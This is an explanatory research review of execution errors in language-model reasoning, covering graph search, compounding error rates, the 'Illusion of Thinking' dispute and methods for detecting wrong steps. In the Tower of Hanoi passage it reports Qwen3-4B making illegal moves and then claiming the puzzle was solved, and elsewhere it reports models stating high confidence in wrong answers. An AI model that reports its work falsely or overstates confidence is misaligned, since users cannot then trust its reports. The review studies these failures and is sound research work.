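### Checking whether a search is finished

In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 1.5 million parameters on search traces from trees of 20 nodes. The models learned breadth-first search considerably faster than depth-first search. The breadth-first traces included the queue, so the model could tell from the most recent text whether any nodes were left. The depth-first traces listed only the visits, so each time the model returned to a node, it had to work out whether it had visited all of that node's children, and those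 visits could be far apart in the trace.

If a check depends on *k* separate pieces of information, and the model retrieves each correctly with probability *r*, the check succeeds with probability $r^k$. With *r* at 0.99, it succeeds 96% of the time for a node with four children and 53% of the time for a node with 64. In a test with a single parent node, Phua and colleagues found that accuracy followed this pattern, except for a deviation at 128 children.

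Listing the visited children again at each return brought accuracy close to 100% at every size, but with 64 children it lengthened a trace from 455 tokens to 7,402. Models trained on the short traces also reached 99.9% accuracy at that size, but needed about 20 passes through the training data instead of fewer than ten. At 128 children, adding special memory tokens instead of restating the list left accuracy below 2%.

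Old text can also mislead a model. In a related experiment on logic problems, the researchers paired points where the search had reached exactly the same state by different routes. An ordinary transformer chose the same next action in only 71% of the pairs, while a version that could not attend to earlier steps did so in all of them. The history therefore affected decisions that should have depended only on the current state.

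These results apply directly only to small models trained on one fixed format. A reasoning model may write down its queue, update it irregularly or not keep one at all. If it works level by level without a queue, it must combine information about many neighbours to decide that the next level is empty, much like the depth-first check. A written queue can also be wrong. In the search that forgets D-F, the queue is empty when the model stops, and the model reads it correctly. A reasoning model can, however, restate the visited set at any point, which the small models could do only if their training traces did. Phua and colleagues did not test pretrained language models, so it is an inference that scattered records also cause errors in those models.

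### Information that reaches the activations but not the answer

A model can also retrieve the right information and then fail to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) calls this a procedural hallucination. In one of the paper's tasks, the prompt assigns "apple" to one name and "banana" to another, adds filler text that often repeats "banana", and then asks for the first value. The repetition makes "banana" a strong competitor to the correct answer.

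With 256 tokens of filler, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of the questions correctly. When it chose a wrong value from the set of possible answers, a probe of its last layer still identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. With 512 tokens, the model got none right and the probe's accuracy fell to 39%. The last layer therefore still held some information about the right answer, but less of it when the filler was longer.

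The researchers also copied activations from runs with harmless filler into runs with misleading filler, because a probe can't show which parts of the network affect the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, copying the output of the last layer's attention recovered 36% of the lost preference for the right value over its competitor. Copying the output of that layer's neurons reduced the preference further. This is causal evidence that the right value can reach the late layers and that processing there affects whether the model outputs it instead of the competitor.

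Restating the right value every 128 tokens had a much larger effect. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. Karim and colleagues designed controls that insert an irrelevant statement or a wrong value, but report no results for them. Repeating the format alone seems unlikely to produce the right word out of about 50 candidates. But restating a value gives the model another copy of it, so the improvement shows only that a nearby copy helps.

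In the eight-node graph, this would mean that information about D-F reaches the late layers while the model is listing D's neighbours, but the model still outputs a competing continuation, such as ending the list after E. The experiments make this plausible but don't demonstrate it, because they used small models on artificial questions and did not examine a reasoning model as it left out an edge. Each question also asked for a single value that was certain to be in the prompt, which is simpler than finding all of a node's neighbours in a list of edges that doesn't state how many there are.

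## How small error rates grow over a long chain

A model that retrieves the right edge 99.7% of the time will seem reliable on a small graph, but a large graph requires hundreds of lookups, and one failure can make the answer wrong.

### The compounding formula

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The first step is right with probability 1 − *e*, the first two with probability (1 − *e*)², and so on:

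$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = (1-e)^n$$

Setting this equal to one half gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{0.693}{e}$$

The approximation works when *e* is small.

| Error rate per step | Success after 100 steps | Success after 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
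| 0.3% | 74% | 5% | 231 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Searching the eight-node graph takes 18 neighbour checks, so a model with an error rate of 0.3% per check would get them all right about 95% of the time. A graph with 400 edges takes 800 checks, and the same model would get them all right about 9% of the time.

Short tests show little of the benefit of a lower error rate. Cutting the per-step error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises success on a ten-step problem only from 90% to 99%, but it makes the chain length at which a model succeeds half the time ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

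With a constant error rate per step, a chain must become about 22 times longer for its success rate to fall from 90% to 10%. If accuracy falls much faster than that as problems grow, either the steps are getting harder or their number is growing faster than the measure of problem size. The abrupt fall in accuracy on DeepRD's path-finding problems may be an example.

### Corrections and knock-on errors

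Models sometimes correct their errors. If a model repairs each error with probability *c*, the chance of a right answer becomes $(1-(1-c)e)^n$. With an error rate of *e* = 0.3% and *n* = 1,000 steps, repairing 30% of errors raises success from 5% to 12%, and repairing 90% raises it to 74%. Harmless errors, such as forgetting an edge between two nodes in the same level, also leave the answer unchanged. An error rate estimated from final answers therefore includes only unrepaired errors that affect the answer.

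One error can also make later statements false. Once a search has missed the edge D-F, its statements about levels 3 and 4 are wrong too, although the model made only one mistake. This doesn't change the formula, which depends only on whether there is a first error. But estimating *e* by counting false statements in a trace counts the same mistake several times.

*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *N* disks to another peg takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, or 127 for seven disks. On move 23, Qwen3-4B, answering without extended thinking, illegally put disk 5 on a peg that held disk 3. It made about 40 more invalid moves and then wrote that all the disks had reached the final peg. It is hard to say how many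 of those moves were new mistakes, because after move 23 the actual positions of the disks no longer matched the ones the model's moves were based on.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

A slip can also make later slips more likely, and Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment that can detect this. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 57. If the next two words are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total becomes −39. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any error is an execution slip.

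Sinha and colleagues measured task accuracy, the share of runs with no mistake so far, and turn accuracy, the share of turns in which the model updated its previous total correctly. An update can still count as correct if the previous total was wrong, so a propagated error doesn't count twice.

The first test used seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They received one word per turn and had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. By the compounding formula, this is an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. However, the first turn is easier than the others because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up one number.

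Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller models had all the knowledge the task requires. The models were nearly perfect over many turns when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers. When they were given the numbers and kept a running total, their accuracy declined slowly, and it fell faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The difficulty came mainly from updating the total while looking up numbers.

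### Earlier mistakes in the context

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. This could be because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when every answer in the history was correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Larger size therefore largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not the effect of earlier mistakes.

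Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a history full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. The experiment shows that errors in the history cause later ones, but it doesn't test this explanation.

Self-conditioning mainly affects what happens after the first error, when a model that might have recovered makes more mistakes instead. It can't cause the first error, because the history is correct until then, so it doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B's error-free runs ended so early.

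Earlier errors had little effect on reasoning models. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The setup also removed the thinking from earlier turns, so the model started each turn afresh, and its traces did not refer back to its earlier answers.

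The second reason limits how far the result applies to a single long trace. In this experiment, the model's past mistakes were short answers that it could ignore. Within a trace, a false step stays in the context, along with everything the model has derived from it. When the researchers left written-out reasoning in the history of Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models, accuracy still fell as they added errors. This is only indirect evidence about a model's own traces, because the researchers generated that reasoning with a program.

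Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns helped it considerably, because the latest total contains everything the model needs. In breadth-first search, though, the model would also have to restate the visited set before older text disappeared. Asking models to recheck their total at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, until the extra text filled its context window. Rechecking made almost no difference to Qwen3's thinking models, which sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

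### How many steps fit in one attempt

In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up at most six words. R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, could add up more than 100. The last column below shows the compounding formula applied to the results for four other reasoning models.

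| Model (2025) | Longest list with at least 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

These error rates are measured after self-correction, because only the final total counted. They are approximate, since the researchers ran only 20 to 50 problems per model to limit costs. Even so, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step is enough to separate GPT-5, which handles thousands of steps, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handles about a hundred.

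In principle, a transformer could add a whole list of numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, which are believed to be harder to multiply in parallel. Without a chain of thought, no model could multiply even two matrices. Thinking made much longer chains of matrices possible, as it had with addition.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

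A public argument in 2025 also centred on long executions. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, including R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles. These included the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

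Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which varied by model and puzzle. Near that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

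In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. He objected, among other things, that the Tower of Hanoi requires too much output. At about ten tokens per move, the full solution fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens for up to 12 disks. In an earlier draft, Lawsen had put the maximum at six or seven disks, assuming that models had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. After correcting this, he acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks, well within the token limit, and argued instead that they chose to stop early. As evidence, the reply quotes a model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

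A revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) responds that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. This is a strong answer to the claim about token limits, because a model that stops to save tokens leaves its solution incomplete, whereas these models made invalid moves long before they reached the limit. The revision also drops puzzles with more than 12 disks.

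Lawsen correctly objected that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

Other critics blamed random sampling. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a long answer gives it more chances to pick a bad one. But when Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always choose the most likely token, it still failed, and slightly earlier, so the most likely token was sometimes wrong. R1 solved no eight-disk puzzles this way, compared with 18.2% under normal sampling.

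*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the claim about output length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. Success still dropped sharply at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't be the whole explanation. But errors can still compound across requests, because splitting the answer doesn't reduce the total number of moves. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, and did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Difficulty therefore doesn't depend only on the number of moves.

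*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used at most eight disks so that token limits would not affect the experiment, and likewise concluded that token limits were not the main constraint.

The positions of the first errors also allow a rough test of the compounding formula. If half the attempts with eight disks fail by move 40, then at the same error rate per move, about 58% of attempts with five disks, which takes 31 moves, would succeed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, so its error rate per move must have been higher in the larger puzzle, even near the beginning. Claude also made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, which a single error rate doesn't explain well either.

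Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials most of the programs were correct. Some critics asked why the original study hadn't allowed tools. Shojaee and colleagues replied that solutions to these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a correct program would be weak evidence that a model can carry out the steps itself. They compared testing without tools to a mathematics exam that requires students to integrate by hand.

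The two sides' experiments are largely compatible. As with the spanning-tree problems, the models could write a correct program but could not reliably carry out the procedure in text, and Sinha and colleagues likewise attribute the failures to execution. This fits the finding that giving the models the algorithm didn't help, since they already had it. Whether these count as reasoning failures depends on whether reasoning includes carrying out a known procedure without error. The River Crossing results are harder to explain this way, because errors can't compound much over an 11-move solution and the model has to find the solution first.

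### GraphWalks scores in 2026

These results come from models of 2025, and later models can search much larger graphs. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports scores on GraphWalks, the OpenAI benchmark described earlier. Besides breadth-first search, the benchmark has a parents task, which asks for every node with an edge leading to a given node. The scores are average F1, in percent:

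| Model | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million tokens | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

Anthropic gives the size of the graphs only in tokens, not in nodes or edges. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is rough, because GPT-5.5's scores come from OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic changed the scoring for its own models. For example, if no nodes lie at the requested depth, Anthropic gives full marks for an empty answer, which would score zero under the published rule.

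Finding a node's parents takes one complete pass through the edge list, while a breadth-first search has to find the neighbours of many nodes. At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 made almost no errors on the parents task but scored 91.1% on the search. At a million tokens, its score fell by about 2.5 points on the parents task and almost 12 on the search. This pattern is consistent with small lookup errors compounding, although the scores are F1 scores rather than probabilities of success, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly.

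The parents task also gives a little evidence that errors are not independent. In four of five runs at 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 missed exactly one node, each time in the same problem, so running the model again would probably not have corrected the mistake.

Release documents from September 2026 report other long-context tests instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.6% on ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* release page reports a retrieval test in which the model must pick out one of eight similar items in a long text. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lookups this accurate should allow longer searches, but the retrieval test doesn't require the model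 to keep a visited set or use one result to find the next.

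## Why a wrong step sounds as sure as a right one

When a model wrongly writes that D's only neighbours are B and E, the sentence reads just like a correct list, so a reader can't tell from the wording that this step in a long trace needs checking. A checker could instead look at the probabilities the model assigned to its words, ask the model how confident it is, or compare several attempts. Each method gives some information about errors, but each can also fail to flag a false step.

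### Tone, token probability and stated confidence

A model learns its tone from its training text. Most written solutions state each step without expressing doubt, because their writers have removed the false starts. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in data used to train models to follow instructions. The median example contained none of these words in five datasets for non-reasoning models, compared with 30 and 170 in two large datasets of reasoning traces.

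Reasoning models often write hedges such as "maybe" and "wait", but these words are not a good guide to errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted hedges in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The count separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81. When Althoubi controlled for answer length, this fell to 0.47, about chance level, so the count had mostly reflected length. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model that runs on Apple devices. A classifier that saw only what a user sees of the model's confident answers had an AUROC of 0.55.

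Token probability measures how likely a token is to follow the text so far, and the most likely continuation can be false. If attention retrieves B and E but not F, a full stop after E naturally ends the list. Once F is missing, the false statement that level 4 is empty follows from the trace, so its probability may be close to 1. A correct step can also have a low probability. The model could list D's three neighbours in six orders, and if these are equally likely, each correct list has a probability of only about one in six.

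Token probabilities only weakly indicate whether a step is wrong. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model without reasoning training, evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step, and checked the steps with a program. Four standard scores based on token probabilities separated wrong steps from right ones with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.62. A fifth score, computed from the raw outputs that the model converts into probabilities, reached 0.76.

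The probability of the final answer may be even harder to interpret after a long chain. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict correctness. For Qwen3-8B, a high answer probability counted in favour of the answer with reasoning turned off, but against it with reasoning turned on. Each signal's weight depends on the other five, so this doesn't prove that the probability is misleading by itself. A plausible reason for the change is that the chain has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so the probability mainly reflects how clearly the chain points to that answer.

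A stated score, such as "confidence: 5 out of 5", is text the model generates on request. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then separately decide whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models working without reasoning, stated scores separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. But the stated scores were usually better at predicting whether the model would show its answer. When Kumaran removed the part of the stated scores that overlapped with token probability, the remainder still predicted that decision but barely predicted correctness. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models. A stated score therefore seems to reflect the model's commitment to an answer more than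 the chance that the answer is right.

### Errors that recur in every sample

Another way to look for doubt is to run the model several times and see whether the answers agree. This works well when the wrong answers differ from run to run. The Apple study *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* found that agreement among five samples detected errors better than signals that take less compute, such as response length and the model's own confidence. But this method can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

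In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats. For each question, they generated one answer by always picking the most likely token, then drew 15 more with some randomness. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing as the first. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

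Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on equal numbers of both kinds of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
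| The same probe plus a probe of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The drop in the first row follows almost entirely from the definition, since a detector that looks for disagreement can't flag an error when all the samples agree. The drops in the other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples. The second model helped because different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. But a second model is not fully independent. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit in which confident errors recurred across models from different companies.

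These were short factual questions, where a model may have learned something false. In graph problems, five attempts could agree on a wrong answer even if each contains a different error. In the eight-node spanning tree, forgetting B-C, wrongly rejecting B-D, or sorting C-E before B-D gives a total of 29. In a path-finding problem with only one route, forgetting any edge on that route can lead to the answer "no path".

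Reasoning also makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, sampling eight answers per problem. For each problem with *n* wrong answers, of which $n_a$ give the answer *a*, the chance that two of them match is:

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If six attempts at the spanning tree are wrong, with four giving 29 and two giving 33, the chance that two of them picked at random give the same answer is (12 + 2)/30, or 47%. On MATH-500, turning reasoning on raised the average of this agreement rate from 38% to 51% for Qwen3-8B and from 30% to 49% for Qwen3-32B. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the averages with and without reasoning covered different problems, but the increase remained when Althoubi used only problems that both versions got wrong at least twice.

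Agreement was still a good signal in these tests, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on MATH-500, compared with 0.95 without it. With reasoning, the model was also right so often that the spread of its wrong answers mattered on far fewer problems. Voting recovered about a quarter of the remaining accuracy on MATH-500 in both reasoning and ordinary models. Weighting the votes by confidence was not significantly better than a simple majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

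The closest evidence on graph algorithms comes from *GTBench*. Five models gave 71 wrong answers to its algorithmic and structural questions, and the researchers ran each of those questions three more times on the same model. All three new answers were also wrong in 50 of the 71 cases, compared with 28 of 51 on the introductory questions. Among the 71 cases, this happened more often for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (39 of 47 combined) than for GPT-5 and Mistral Large 3 (11 of 24).

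These reruns show that the answers were wrong again, but not that they were wrong in the same way. A model that fails a question 90% of the time will fail all three reruns 73% of the time, even if it makes a new mistake on each one. GPT-4o graded the answers, and if it marked a correct answer wrong, it might well do so again on every rerun. Still, in most of these cases, anyone who reran the model to check an answer would have received only wrong answers, and if those answers matched, resampling would not have revealed the error.

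### A probe that predicts wrong answers

A model's activations may contain information about an error that the text doesn't show. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a trace would end in a wrong answer. They tested nine models on 100 MATH-500 problems each and trained the probes on the activations at the last token of the complete trace.

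On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, versus 0.82 for comparing five sampled answers and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces, nearly as high as the 4.87 for right ones. In 65% of the wrong traces, stated confidence was at least 4 while the probe's estimated probability of an error was above 50%.

The results for other models were less consistent. Yuan and colleagues give scores on separate problems for only five of the nine models, and the other four of those five scored between 0.72 and 0.85. The 0.85 was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on R1's traces and the only reasoning model in the study. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest score, 0.98, but this came from cross-validation on the 100 training problems, which the researchers also used to choose the best layer. That model solved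 only 33% of the problems, while the 7B version solved 62%. This unexpected reversal could mean that some answers failed for reasons such as formatting or being cut short, which a probe might detect easily.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that the signal is hidden from the reader. After the first step of a trace, a probe of Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier based on the words of that step had 0.59. This gap applies only to the first step, and the estimate for the probe comes from 89 traces, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84. The comparison is also uneven, because the model's activations reflect the question as well as the first step, while the text classifier was given only the step. A classifier that was also given the question, or one that did more than weigh individual words, might have closed much of the gap.

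The researchers then tried to use the signal to improve the reasoning of Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, in four ways:

- They subtracted the direction associated with errors from the activations as the model wrote. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- They generated up to 12 traces per problem and picked the one that the probe rated best. With 12 traces, this gave 62% accuracy for the 3B model, compared with 75% for a majority vote. At least one trace was right for 88% of the problems.
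- They had the model try again. Retrying every problem lowered accuracy by three points, letting the probe choose between the two attempts changed nothing, and retrying only the problems that were actually wrong gained one point.
- They copied activations from a correct trace into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal blend of the two reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal indicates an error but plays no part in producing one, though their experiments don't fully establish this. Inserting activations from another trace could ruin the output regardless of the error signal, because those activations encode a different text. In a variant of the last experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, although the scores suggest that the test had only about 15 problems.

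### Problem difficulty as an explanation

A probe could also predict wrong answers by recognising hard problems. Suppose a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy problem and one of ten right on a hard one. A probe that distinguishes only between the two problems, and rates every attempt at the hard one as more likely to be wrong, has an AUROC of 0.90. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUROC is 0.5.

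Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda A_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In a study with only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, so a high AUROC alone can't show that the probe has learned anything about the attempt.

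To see how much difficulty alone could explain, Bulut predicted whether an R1 answer was right from R1's success in its other attempts at the same problem. Without using the trace, this method had an AUROC of 0.87 on 192,315 answers. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's activations after only four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.85 across problems, but 0.50 when comparing attempts at the same problem, measured on the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts. A probe retrained to make this same-problem comparison reached an average of at most 0.56, and much of that came from three problems on which the model rarely failed.

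Bulut rebuilt a probe from a different study and tested it on only the first 512 tokens of each trace, so the result doesn't rule out a signal at the moment of a slip. Yuan and colleagues ran their own control on complete traces. In problems with both right and wrong attempts, the wrong ones scored higher by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations in three models, but by only 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B, with 13 to 24 problems per model. In the R1 distillation, with 14 problems, the wrong attempts scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. This control therefore found some evidence of a signal beyond difficulty in ordinary models, but none in the reasoning model.

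If the probe mostly measures how hard a problem is, it would give all 12 attempts at that problem similar scores. That would also explain why it was so poor at choosing among them.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Planting an error in some copies of a problem avoids this difficulty confound, because each problem appears with and without the error. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk did this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) with 500 arithmetic word problems of two to four steps. They replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a false one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and trained probes to tell the altered versions from the originals.

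The probes had AUROCs above 0.98 for all five models tested, including Qwen3-4B with reasoning turned on. They also detected types of error missing from their training data, with AUROCs above 0.91, so they had learned something more general than one kind of wrong number. But none of the four ordinary models hedged in any of its 258 answers, and Qwen3-4B with reasoning on hedged in only 1% to 2%. When asked for a confidence score, models chose one of two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

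The same probes could not predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. This is not very surprising, because learning to give every altered trace a high score doesn't require ranking those traces by how much harm the error will do. The result is also harder to interpret because a trace counted as a failure only if the model got the original version right and the altered one wrong. The comparison group therefore included problems that the model couldn't solve in either version. The ordinary models solved only 23% to 31% of the originals, and Qwen3-4B with reasoning solved 13%, so in most cases the planted error could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

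Goel and colleagues also had the model redo the steps that the probe flagged. The probe then flagged steps much less often, but accuracy did not improve to match. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one that looked least like an error worked best. In Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four answers without making any correct answer wrong.

Models can detect a planted error more easily than their own. If a model would normally write 60 but the text contains 61, the result of its computation doesn't match the text. When the model makes the error itself, its computation produced the wrong number, and running it again may well give the same result. Likewise, if attention fails to retrieve the edge D-F the first time, checking D's neighbours uses the same mechanism on the same list, so it may fail again.

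In Tsui's main experiment, 14 models without reasoning training were given the same error either in the user's message or in their own unfinished answer. Their success rate at correcting it was on average 64.5% lower in the second case. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models could often correct the error but did not do so unprompted. Reasoning models had little or no gap. When Tsui took natural errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A detector's success on planted errors may therefore be a poor predictor of its success on natural ones. The addition probes described earlier are more encouraging because they detected errors that the model had made itself.

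### An error feature in a version of DeepSeek-R1

An informal experiment looked for the part of the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that makes it notice mistakes. It used chains of thought on mathematics problems, cut off about halfway. In one copy of each chain, the last number was wrong. If the model notices the error, its next sentence is more likely to start with a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Actually".

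The experiment started with about 49,000 pairs and kept the about 21,000 in which the false number made these words much more likely. The average difference between the two versions' activations at layer 20 gives a single direction. Copying only the component along this direction from one version to the other reproduced most of the change in the next word. Setting this component high made the model "correct" chains that had no error, and setting it low made the model continue past real errors without comment.

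This component was already active at the false number, before the model could write "Wait". In at least one natural chain, it was also strongly active at a real mistake that the model never corrected. The claim that the model can detect an error without mentioning it is based on that case.

The steering results are good evidence that the direction affects whether the model starts to correct itself, which the probe of Yuan and colleagues could not show. They don't show that it detects errors reliably, because the experiment excluded more than half of the pairs, those in which the model reacted little or not at all, and did not measure how often the feature misses natural errors or responds to correct steps. Part of the direction also directly raises the probability of words like "Wait", although most of the direction's effect passes through later layers. Even when the model writes "Wait",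 it may not find the right answer.

### Looking for errors in the computation itself

A probe reads a network's state at one point. Zhao and colleagues instead tried to use a record of how the network produced each step, a method they call circuit-based reasoning verification.

In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced the block of neurons with a transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates the block's output using a small number of active features. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication. For every reasoning step, the researchers worked backwards from the model's output to find which features and input tokens contributed to it. This produced an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, input tokens and possible outputs, and whose edges show how strongly one node influences another. They then removed the weakest connections,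 described each graph with statistics such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong.

They tested it on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. A program checked the steps in the first two sets, and a larger language model judged those in GSM8K, with people reviewing part of its work. The AUROCs were:

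| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best other method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Attribution graphs did best on every task, but even on arithmetic, catching 95% of wrong steps meant flagging 37% of the correct ones. If 1% of steps were wrong, only about one flagged step in forty would actually be wrong. The method also takes too much computation for routine use, and the researchers present it as a way to study errors.

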